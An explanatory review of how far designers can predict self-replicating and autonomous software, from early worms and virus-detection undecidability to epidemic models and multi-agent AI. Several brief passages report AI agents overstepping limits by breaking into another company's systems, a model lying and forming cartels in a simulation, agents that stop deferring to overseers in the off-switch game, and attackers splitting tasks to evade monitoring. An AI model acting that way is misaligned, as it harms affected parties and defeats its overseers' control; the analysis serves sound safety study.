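# How Far Designers Can Predict the Collective Behaviour of Self-Replicating and Autonomous Software

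## Replicating and autonomous programs, and what it means to predict them

A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself, on one machine or across many. Programmers have written such programs since the early 1970s for research, useful work and attacks, and some have spread further than intended. Programs that do not copy themselves but act without step-by-step instructions, including the AI agents that companies now run in large numbers, have also surprised their designers. Computer scientists have used proofs, mathematical models, reports of failures and laboratory experiments to study how far designers can predict what these programs will do, especially what many of them will do together.

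### Kinds of program

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Creeper, an early demonstration program on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the Internet. Creeper would begin printing a file, stop, transfer itself to another machine and start running there. It used only one machine at a time, so it did not replicate. A later version sometimes left copies of itself behind as it moved, which made it a self-replicating program.

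A worm is a self-replicating program that spreads from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the Internet in November 1988. A virus spreads by attaching itself to other programs or files. Fred Cohen wrote one for a security seminar in 1983. His definition allows a virus to insert "a possibly evolved copy of itself", which matters for prediction because the copy may differ from the program its author examined.

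People have disputed these names. Some analysts called the 1988 program a virus because they regarded the whole Internet as its host. Others did so because they thought it was destructive and believed that worms were not. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, answered that intent and effect are hard to judge, so the name should depend on how a program spreads.

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. For example, a program might rent extra servers when traffic rises. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses over many steps to pursue a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, which works through a computer's command line, is one. There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, selected for agency, impact and practicality.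 To meet the agency criterion, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, make changes in its surroundings, and cope with new or loosely specified tasks. The index uses words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing intentions to the software, and this convention is sensible for worms too.

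An AI agent does not have to replicate itself to exist in large numbers, because its developer can start thousands of copies. Predicting what those copies will do together is then much the same problem as if the agent had made them itself.

### Three questions of prediction

A designer who claims to know how a program will behave may mean what one copy does in one run, what one copy does in every environment it may meet, or what many copies do together. A designer can know one of these and still know almost nothing about the others.

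Shoch and Hupp's own worms illustrate the difference. They ran useful jobs on more than 100 computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, many of which stood idle at night. Each worm was made up of segments, one per machine, that exchanged status reports. If a segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and started a replacement there.

A single run can show whether a segment is able to copy itself to an idle machine and start, but not what it will do when the network malfunctions. Shoch and Hupp describe a two-segment worm whose segments run at opposite ends of a cable, with a repeater in the middle. If somebody disconnects the repeater, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and starts a replacement on its own side. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two worms instead of the one the designers wanted, even though every segment followed its rule.

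The number of machines caused another kind of problem. At the end of one kind of test, as many as 120 machines had to restart by loading a program from a server. Doing so all at once could overwhelm the server, so the experimenters made each machine wait for a roughly random time first. Nobody could have found this problem by examining one machine, because it depended on when all the machines restarted and how many the server could handle at once.

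*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, separating risks that arise when one agent interacts with its tools, memory and surroundings from risks that arise when many agents communicate, imitate one another and coordinate. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. The paper adds that small changes in the agents or the connections between them can greatly alter what the whole group does.

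Some properties are compositional, meaning that a group is certain to have them if every member does. For example, the Xerox worms contained no code for writing to a disk, so no number of them could corrupt a disk that a user had left in an idle machine.

Agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a small case. Suppose that leaking a confidential file requires both reading the file and sending data outside the company. If one agent can only read and another can only send, neither can leak the file alone, but together they can. The proof needs only three capabilities, counting the forbidden one, and one dependency that requires two capabilities together. The failure cannot arise when each capability depends on only one other.

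The theorem means that checking every component separately does not prove the assembled system safe. It does not establish how often real systems fail this way, but attackers have exploited the gap at least once. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers split the work into tasks that looked benign and gave them to separate instances of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm once the hackers had spread it across the tasks.

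### Where results part from intent

The most familiar cause is a programming error, where the code does not do what its author thought it did. The 1988 worm, for example, contained a routine for sending a message to a machine at Berkeley, but a coding mistake kept it from ever sending anything.

A program without errors can still fail in an environment unlike the one its author assumed. The Xerox worms had trouble when network links carried messages in only one direction. One segment's records then showed a complete worm while another's showed a missing segment, so the second segment added a machine that the worm did not need.

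Programs can also behave unexpectedly because they interact with copies of themselves or with other people's programs. Software engineers have long studied this problem under names such as "feature interaction". *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reviews work on components that pass their own checks but behave incompatibly when combined, in some cases only under particular configurations.

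The program itself may also change after release. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. They suspected, but could not confirm, that one copy had been corrupted in transit and that its damaged start-up code then crashed every machine it reached. Such accidental changes are mutations, while learning changes a program by design. New instructions can also redirect an AI agent without altering its code. Agents receive both instructions and data as text, so an outsider may be able to steer an agent by planting commands in a web page it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. Messages from other agents can have a similar effect.

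These causes often act together. With the disconnected repeater, an unforeseen environment triggered an unwanted interaction. It still helps to distinguish them because they call for different precautions. For example, carefully reading the original code may reveal an error in it, but cannot reveal that a copy will later become corrupted.

### A group that fails while every member works

Suppose 80 client programs use one server. Each client sends a new request every ten seconds, at evenly staggered times, so the server receives eight requests per second. It can handle ten per second and processes them in order of arrival. A client that gets no answer within five seconds sends the request again, up to three times, and ignores any late answer to an earlier attempt.

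Now the server freezes for three seconds. Twenty-four requests pile up, but none waits longer than three seconds and no client retries. The server can handle two extra requests per second, so it clears the backlog in twelve seconds.

On another day the freeze lasts ten seconds. Eighty new requests arrive, and from the fifth second onwards clients also resend unanswered requests, which adds forty more. When the server resumes, 120 requests are queued, so a new request has to wait twelve seconds. Its client gives up after five seconds and sends it again, as do all the others. Soon each request reaches the server four times, so 32 requests arrive per second and the server can handle only ten. Every answer now comes too late, even though the server is working at full speed.

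Without retries, the same freeze would have left 80 requests in the queue, which the server would have cleared in 40 seconds. With retries, the queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 2.5 per second, less than a third of the load the server handled easily before. A test with a single client would not have revealed the problem, because retries would have worked as intended. The client would have repeated its request after five seconds and again after ten, and received its answer as soon as the server was back.

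Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the shock ends. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle an average of 10 requests per second and received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. They raised the load to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the load returned to normal, the queue still had not emptied. This effect does not occur in the standard queueing model without retries, because the queue there tends either to drain or to grow.

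*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) likewise models a retry system that survives one surge in load and collapses under another. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues drew on a decade of experience with very large systems in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They concluded that such failures can occur without hardware faults, configuration errors or software bugs, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

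### Kinds of designer

Whether an outcome departs from intent depends on what the designer wanted. An experimenter releases a program partly to find out what it will do. Shoch and Hupp expected surprises, and they had built in an emergency signal that stopped every worm on the network because of an "ill-formed but very real concern". Someone who writes a useful tool has to serve other people without getting in their way, so even modest overuse of their machines is a failure. An attacker may also want limits, such as damage to only one victim or a spread slow enough to escape notice. Those limits are hard to test in secret, because the attacker can hardly ask outsiders to try the program first.

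Much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. The developer chooses the data, tasks and rewards, then tests the agent to see how it behaves. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced its model's lying and cartel-forming in a simulated business partly to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training and some business-specific training. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts a larger surprise for OpenAI that year. The company had set agents to work independently, but they organised themselves and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

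### Establishing what a designer meant

Anyone who claims that a program went beyond its designer's intent needs evidence of that intent, and good evidence is scarce. Many experts analysed the 1988 worm, but its author's intent remained unclear. Spafford noted that the code contained nothing that would explicitly damage a system, which is consistent with a harmless experiment. It also contained nothing that would halt its spread, which makes it unlikely that the author wanted it to stay confined. Spafford concluded that nobody could infer the motive from the code, its effects or people's experience of the author.

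A limit written into the code is better evidence, though it too can be ambiguous. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Avoiding extra copies would have spared the machine's users, but, as the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Morris* (1991), it would also have made the worm harder to detect.

More than a year after the event, Morris testified that he had wanted to see whether he could write a program that would spread as widely as possible, and that he had taken steps to make it harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild* (1990). He faced up to five years in prison and had a legal reason to describe his aims modestly, because the felony provisions required a more sweeping intent than the misdemeanour provision did, as the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* explained. His testimony may still be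 true, but it needs support from evidence outside the defence, and the program's check for existing copies provides some.

Official findings do not establish what Morris expected the worm to do. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that Cornell's commission of inquiry worked from computer files, telephone records and interviews, but that Morris declined to speak to it on legal advice. The commission found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and allowed that he might have had no explicit purpose. His conviction also settles little, because the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain access, but not that he intended to cause damage.

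Claims from unnamed officials pose a different problem because they can be hard to check. Federal officials who asked for anonymity told Spafford about witness statements and early versions of the code on Cornell's machines, which helped establish who wrote the worm. Cornell's published report gave independent grounds for the same conclusion. But readers often have no second source for claims about a program's purpose. They cannot tell how an official knows, what the official's agency gains from the story, or whether two officials are repeating the same document.

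AI companies also have an interest in how the public sees their intentions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the agents' actions as unintended. Outsiders had some chance to examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and the company could redact what they published.

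### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every program that meets its assumptions, so it can show that a guarantee fails or that no general method of prediction exists. It cannot show how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Mathematical models come closer to practice. They identify the quantities that determine whether a disturbance dies out or grows, but someone still has to measure those quantities. Alvaro and colleagues had to calibrate their model against short simulation runs before its numbers were reliable. It could then map the dangerous conditions in milliseconds, whereas a load test on a real service can take a day or more.

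Case reports record what happened at full scale and among real users. But people tend to write them after failures, and seldom when programs behave as expected, so a collection of cases is a poor guide to how often failures occur. It also doesn't show what the next failure will be. Bronson and colleagues regard finding a systematic way to withstand unknown metastable failures as an open problem.

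Laboratory experiments are the best source on causes because researchers can change one condition and watch the effect, but the results may not hold in larger, less orderly settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents interact at scale. The AI incidents of 2026 provide some of the realism that experiments lack, but the developer usually holds the logs and decides who may read them. Expert judgement can address questions on which nobody has data, and it is most trustworthy when the experts have made similar forecasts before and seen how they turned out.

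## What theory says cannot be worked out in advance

Computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, such as whether a program is a virus, however fast computers become. These proofs concern a single method that has to work for every program. A designer usually wants to know about one particular program, so the proofs are less limiting than people often assume.

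### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, but one that counts up from ten and stops only at zero will run forever. The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no single procedure can do this for every program.

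Suppose a procedure could take any program and always finish with the right answer about whether that program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The procedure is wrong about this program either way, so no such procedure can exist. A yes-or-no question about programs is called undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

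In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a program runs a sealed-off computation that may or may not finish, and then deletes a file. It deletes the file only if the computation finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will delete the file could therefore solve the halting problem.

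Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but that safety depends on what the program does.

### Cohen's self-contradicting virus

Fred Cohen used the same kind of argument for viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He supposed that a procedure D could correctly determine whether any program was a virus, meaning a program that infects others with copies of itself. He then described a program that contains D and uses it to check itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both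 cases, and the proof does not require anyone to run the program.

Because a virus may change as it copies itself, Cohen also asked whether a general procedure could tell if two versions of a program behave alike. He again assumed that one existed and constructed two versions that each use it to compare the pair. If the procedure answers "alike", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it answers "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The procedure is wrong in both cases and therefore cannot exist. A designer whose program changes as it copies itself has no general way to confirm that a later copy still does what the original did.

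Watching a program run does not avoid the problem of recognising a virus by its appearance. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, sometimes compiles a new version of itself. By Cohen's definition that makes it a virus, though a legitimate one. Whether it does so depends on its input, so an observer would still have to recognise the relevant inputs by their appearance.

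Any virus checker that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, but its designer can choose the kind of mistake. A checker that rejects every program it cannot clear can avoid letting any virus through. It would reject Cohen's program, which would then be harmless, so the result would be one false alarm. Cohen suggested that defenders might accept many false alarms, and even some missed viruses, to catch a large number. He added that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), the computer scientist David Evans likewise argues that solutions can work well in practice even if none can work in theory.

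Cohen also looked for ways to limit a virus without recognising it. A virus can reach everyone on a system if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and their machines can run it as a program. He concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy then available. Letting information travel only a few steps might also limit a virus, but tracking its exact path takes too much computation. Less precise tracking has to block any sharing that might be unsafe, so it stops more and more legitimate sharing until users are nearly isolated.

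### Running only what somebody has proved

A designer can still prove that a particular program is safe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues describe how to build infinitely many such programs. The designer starts with components that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it, so every program built this way has the property. The designer can then refuse to run anything else. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes this policy for advanced AI. People would rely on machine-checkable proofs, so they would not have to trust the AI that wrote them.

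Melo and colleagues also describe a filter for programs that are certain to finish. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any that fails with a harmless one, so every released output is guaranteed to pass the check. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

Proofs have the same weakness, because they cover only the property that somebody wrote down. A commenter in the online discussion *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* argues that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it threatens nothing else, since the second proof needs a list of all the ways its actions could harm the rest of the world.

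A single pass through a language model always finishes because it takes a fixed amount of computation. An AI agent runs the model in a loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that the loop may never end and that judging each output separately does not guarantee anything about the whole sequence. They propose a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. For software that copies itself, the counter would also have to cover the copies, because a copy started elsewhere before the limit could keep running after the original stopped.

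### Finite machines

The proofs by Turing, Rice and Cohen assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory can be in only 2^M different states. If it receives no outside input and does nothing at random, it will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. After 2^M steps it must therefore have either stopped or entered a loop, so one can find out whether it halts by running it for that many steps.

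One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that finite memory is not enough. They want designers to build systems that are certain to finish within a feasible number of steps, and that can end in so few ways, perhaps 32, that specialists could study each one.

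These numbers measure how much work it takes to examine every state separately, but a proof can cover enormous numbers of states at once. For example, a reader could confirm that the Xerox worms never wrote to a disk without working through the states of their memory.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system. Whether a guarantee holds for every possible finite configuration is again undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can determine, for every program that rewrites itself, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. The paper's conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

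That conclusion is too strong for a system whose designer allows only changes proven to preserve the property. Such a system would have to reject useful changes that nobody could prove safe, which Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts as a loss of generality, but many designers would accept that loss.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper proves that it is undecidable whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. The proof follows the file-deletion example above, with harm to people in place of file deletion.

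This proves only that no procedure works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input, because both the machine and the state of the world it responds to are arbitrarily complex. They conclude that containment is impossible to compute, and that even in the best case, decisions about whether a machine is harmful would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate.

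Their definition of containment is unusually demanding because the controller must block the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act at all other times. A sealed box that lets nothing out would keep everyone safe but fail this test. The theorem therefore rules out combining perfect safety with full use of the machine, but it leaves open the possibility of a controller that errs only by blocking harmless actions.

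Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disputed the assumption about arbitrary programs in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They wrote that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either.

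Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions.

CSER is right about what the theorem proves, but the assumption has become more realistic since 2021 because AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. A designer cannot verify in advance all the code such an agent may write, but can restrict where that code runs. Engineers have produced machine-checked proofs of isolation for some operating-system software. CSER also concedes that a program may be predictable in principle and still too complicated for anyone to foresee its consequences, a practical problem that would remain even if the halting problem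 had a solution.

### Systems that have to be run

Sometimes a method of prediction exists but takes as long as the event it predicts. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) credits the idea of computational irreducibility to Stephen Wolfram, who studied it in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change by one fixed rule. If the rule moves the whole pattern one cell to the right at each step, anyone can immediately describe the result of a million steps. In an irreducible system, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to work through them all.

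Irreducibility is therefore different from undecidability. The state of an irreducible system after any given number of steps can always be computed, but not early enough to be a useful forecast.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines a process as irreducible if any computation of its nth state has to follow approximately the same path as computing all the earlier states in turn. The paper proves that no computation of the nth state of such a process can be faster than simulating it.

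The theorem applies only to systems that meet the definition, and it is hard to show that a particular system does. A standard candidate is rule 110, a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Another is Langton's ant, a marker that moves around a grid, turning according to each square's colour and then changing that colour. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody had yet rigorously shown that either is irreducible in this sense. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* cites work suggesting that irreducibility can depend on how one represents the problem. So the claim that people can understand a particular worm or AI agent only by running it is a conjecture, though often a reasonable one.

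Even a system without shortcuts may have limits that are easy to prove. In rule 110, each cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step, so we know without running the system that changing one cell cannot affect anything more than a thousand cells away within a thousand steps. Similarly, a designer who cannot predict what a program will do may still be able to prove how far its effects can reach.

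### Any number of copies

The designer of a self-replicating program often does not know how many copies there will be. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) surveys research on groups in which every member runs the same simple program with a fixed, finite memory. A computer can in principle check every state that such a group can reach for any particular number of copies, but whether the group will behave as intended for every number of copies is undecidable in general.

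Many copies of a small program can together imitate a large one. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of cells. Each copy can act as one cell, so a large enough group can carry out any computation that finishes. Deciding whether a group of some size will ever reach a certain state is therefore a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) credits the general result to Apt and Kozen, who proved it in 1986.

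Some designs avoid this difficulty because they have a cut-off. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) defines this as a number of copies such that, if a group of that size behaves correctly, every larger group will too, so the designer only has to check one group. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure for finding cut-offs in a restricted class of multi-agent systems, and suggests that it would suit negotiations and auctions.

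A cut-off can be larger than one would guess from the program. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a small program that can reach a particular state only when at least 16 copies run together. The copies move around two cycles, one of three steps and one of five. When the cycle lengths have no common factor, the number of copies required is their product plus one. Testing every possible run of 15 copies would therefore miss that state, even if it were dangerous.

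### When safe members make an unsafe group

Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, as with the two agents that could leak a file only together. A system's reliability also can't be worked out from the reliability of each agent unless their failures are independent. Suppose two agents check the same work and each misses one error in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one error in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, both could miss as many as one in 100. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that agents built on the same model can fail together. It finds that existing techniques for constraining agents deal with single agents or single turns, and that none guarantees a minimum reliability for the whole system.

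*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines corrigibility, which matters for keeping control of AI. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. In the paper's model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Only the human knows what acting is worth, but the human sometimes chooses badly. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

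If an agent's beliefs about the value of acting follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, then the agent is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. It therefore stops deferring to the human if it becomes confident enough or the human seems too error-prone.

An earlier version of the paper gives a simple example of what can change with two agents. Two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. The table shows one system's payoffs for each combination of choices, and the other's mirror them.

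| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system is corrigible alone, because waiting is its best choice when the other is off. When both are on, both waiting is a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, because neither would gain by changing its choice. Both acting is also stable, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting than by waiting, by three to two. Both would have done better, though, if both had waited. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is a best choice for every agent in every Nash equilibrium, so this group is not corrigible.

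The published paper finds the same failure without rivalry between countries, when both agents share one overseer and receive the same payoff. Each agent controls an advertising campaign and is mildly optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If both campaigns run, they share a fixed budget. Each agent would wait for the overseer's decision if the other agent were off. When both are on, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, because an agent that waits risks letting the overseer run only the other campaign, which the agent thinks is harmful.

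For simplicity, the model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs, and that the value of their joint action depends only on what each action would be worth alone. The overseer's mistakes are essential, because if the overseer always picked the best available outcome, an agent could never expect to do worse by waiting.

Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, because each agent then faces the same comparison whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from exact addition can break corrigibility. For example, when σ and β both equal one, an agent is corrigible alone if μ is at most 0.5. An agent with μ at 0.4 meets this condition, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, it will no longer wait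 when the other agent acts.

An agent with a μ of 0.2 would still wait despite the same bonus. So in this model, a designer who knew how far the agents' joint effects could depart from a simple sum could leave a margin for the difference. The advertising agents had almost no margin, since their means were 0.48 and the limit was 0.5. Anderson cites this work when discussing observed group failures of AI agents, some of which seem to have involved imitation more than a race to act first.

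## Mathematical models of spread, checked against measured outbreaks

A designer can estimate how many copies a program will make without following what each copy does. Epidemiologists similarly count infected people and ignore what happens inside each body. In the early 1990s, computer scientists applied epidemiologists' equations to computer viruses and worms. They could later compare the equations with detailed measurements from two large outbreaks, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003.

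### The simplest epidemic model

Suppose that a network contains a fixed number of vulnerable machines and that each copy of a worm picks its targets at random. Let i be the fraction of vulnerable machines that are infected at time t, and let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one copy reaches per hour. At first almost all of those machines are uninfected, so each copy makes about β new copies per hour. Later a fraction i of them already have the worm, so each copy makes only β(1 − i) new ones. Multiplying by the fraction of machines that hold a copy gives the rate of change of i, written di/dt:

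di/dt = βi(1 − i)

While i is small, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, as e^(βt), and doubles every 0.69/β hours. Growth is fastest when half the machines are infected, then slows as targets run out, producing an S-shaped logistic curve. The equation counts infected machines rather than copies, so it leaves out the overload that the 1988 worm caused by infecting the same machines repeatedly.

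Because growth is exponential, a small error in the growth rate β can cause a large error in the predicted number of copies at a given time, but a much smaller one in the predicted time by which most machines are infected. Starting from one copy, a β of 1.5 per hour gives about 8,100 copies after six hours, while a β one-fifth higher, 1.8, gives about 49,000, or six times as many. If there are 360,000 vulnerable machines, the worm reaches half of them after about eight and a half hours at the lower rate and just over seven at the higher one.

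### The reproduction number

In this first model, nobody removes the worm, so any worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine. In practice, users restart, repair and disconnect their computers. If infected machines lose the worm at a rate of δ per hour, a copy survives for an average of 1/δ hours. The average number of further copies it makes is the reproduction number, R, which equals β/δ while targets are plentiful.

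At an R of 0.9, one copy leads on average to 0.9 copies in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on. Including the original, the average total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten copies. At an R of 1.1, each generation is on average a tenth larger than the last, and the outbreak can grow until it runs short of targets. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) apply a standard theorem that this kind of spread is certain to die out if and only if each copy produces on average at most one new copy.

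A program with an R above one can still die out, because the first few copies may all disappear before they reproduce. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2006) gives an equation for a large network in which every machine can reach every other and cleaned machines become immune. If the outbreak takes off, the fraction f of machines it eventually infects satisfies f = 1 − e^(−Rf). The chance that an outbreak starting from one machine takes off is also f. For an R of 1.1, f is about 0.18, so the program dies out early about four times in five and otherwise infects about 18% of the network. A designer who saw it die out in a single trial could easily conclude, wrongly, that it cannot spread.

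Chance also affects the size of outbreaks below the threshold. Sellke and colleagues simulated Code Red on the assumption that each copy could try only 10,000 addresses. About 360,000 of the Internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, or roughly one in 11,930, so R was a little over 0.8. With ten machines infected at the start, the expected total was 58 infected machines. One simulated outbreak stopped at 55 and another reached about 300.

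In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) ran a simulated worm 100 times in a population of a million machines and found that the runs never differed by more than 0.23% of the population. Their conclusion that random events average out in a large outbreak is sound once thousands of copies exist. But their simulation removed most of the randomness early in the outbreak, because every copy started with the same delay between attempts and almost every early attempt found a new target.

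### Who can infect whom

Viruses of the early 1990s travelled mostly on floppy disks, so each machine could infect only the few others whose owners shared disks with its owner. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM allowed for this in a 1991 model. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) describes the Kephart and White model. If each infected machine infects each of its contacts at a rate b, and the average machine has k contacts, then the total infection rate β is bk. With a cure rate of δ, the outbreak dies out when b/δ is below 1/k. Machines in this model can catch the virus again after a cure, so above the threshold the infection persists, settling at a level where a fraction 1 − 1/R of machines are infected at any time, with R equal to β/δ. For an R of 1.1, that fraction is 9%.

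In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White compared theory with virus incidents in a large, stable group of PCs. They found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in any incident, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which Kephart and White attribute to people exchanging software within small circles.

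In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) examined reports of 814 viruses between 1996 and 2000. Many viruses disappeared within two months. The rest typically lasted six to fourteen months, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks, but they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. The 1991 model explains this combination poorly. In that model, a virus can persist at such a low level only if its R is barely above one, and it would be a strange coincidence if every surviving virus had that value.

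Their explanation was that some machines have far more connections than others. These hubs catch a virus often and pass it to many machines each time. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold in simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines, and their equations give the same result for a network of unlimited size. They also found that slow-spreading viruses infect very few machines. In their example the average machine has six connections, so the threshold for b/δ in the 1991 model is one sixth, or about 0.17. A virus with a b/δ of 0.1 would die out in an evenly connected network, but it persists on roughly 7% of machines in the network with hubs. At 0.05 it persists on about 0.25%.

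This fits the puzzling reports well, but it can be checked only against the general pattern of survival, because nobody had measured how fast the viruses spread or mapped the connections they used. The small circles of software exchange that Kephart and White proposed could also explain slow growth.

Chakrabarti and colleagues found a threshold for a network of any shape. They describe the network by its adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per machine and a 1 wherever two machines are connected. The threshold for b/δ is 1/λ, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If each extra step multiplies the number of routes by λ, and a virus crosses each connection with probability below 1/λ, the expected number of infections shrinks at each step.

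Calculating the threshold from the average number of connections can greatly overestimate it. In a network of one hub and 10,000 machines connected only to it, the average is about two connections per machine, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 100, the square root of 10,000, so the actual threshold is 0.01.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to a wide range of epidemic models, each of which needs only one additional constant, and *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still uses it to define the threshold. The threshold is more reliable for showing that an outbreak will stay small than for predicting that it will grow large. Draief and colleagues proved that, when cleaned machines become immune, an outbreak below the threshold stays small relative to a large network. An outbreak above the threshold can also stay small. In a ring where each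 machine has two neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is two, so a virus that crosses each connection with a probability of 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.5. It still infects only 19 machines on average, however large the ring, because one failure in each direction stops it.

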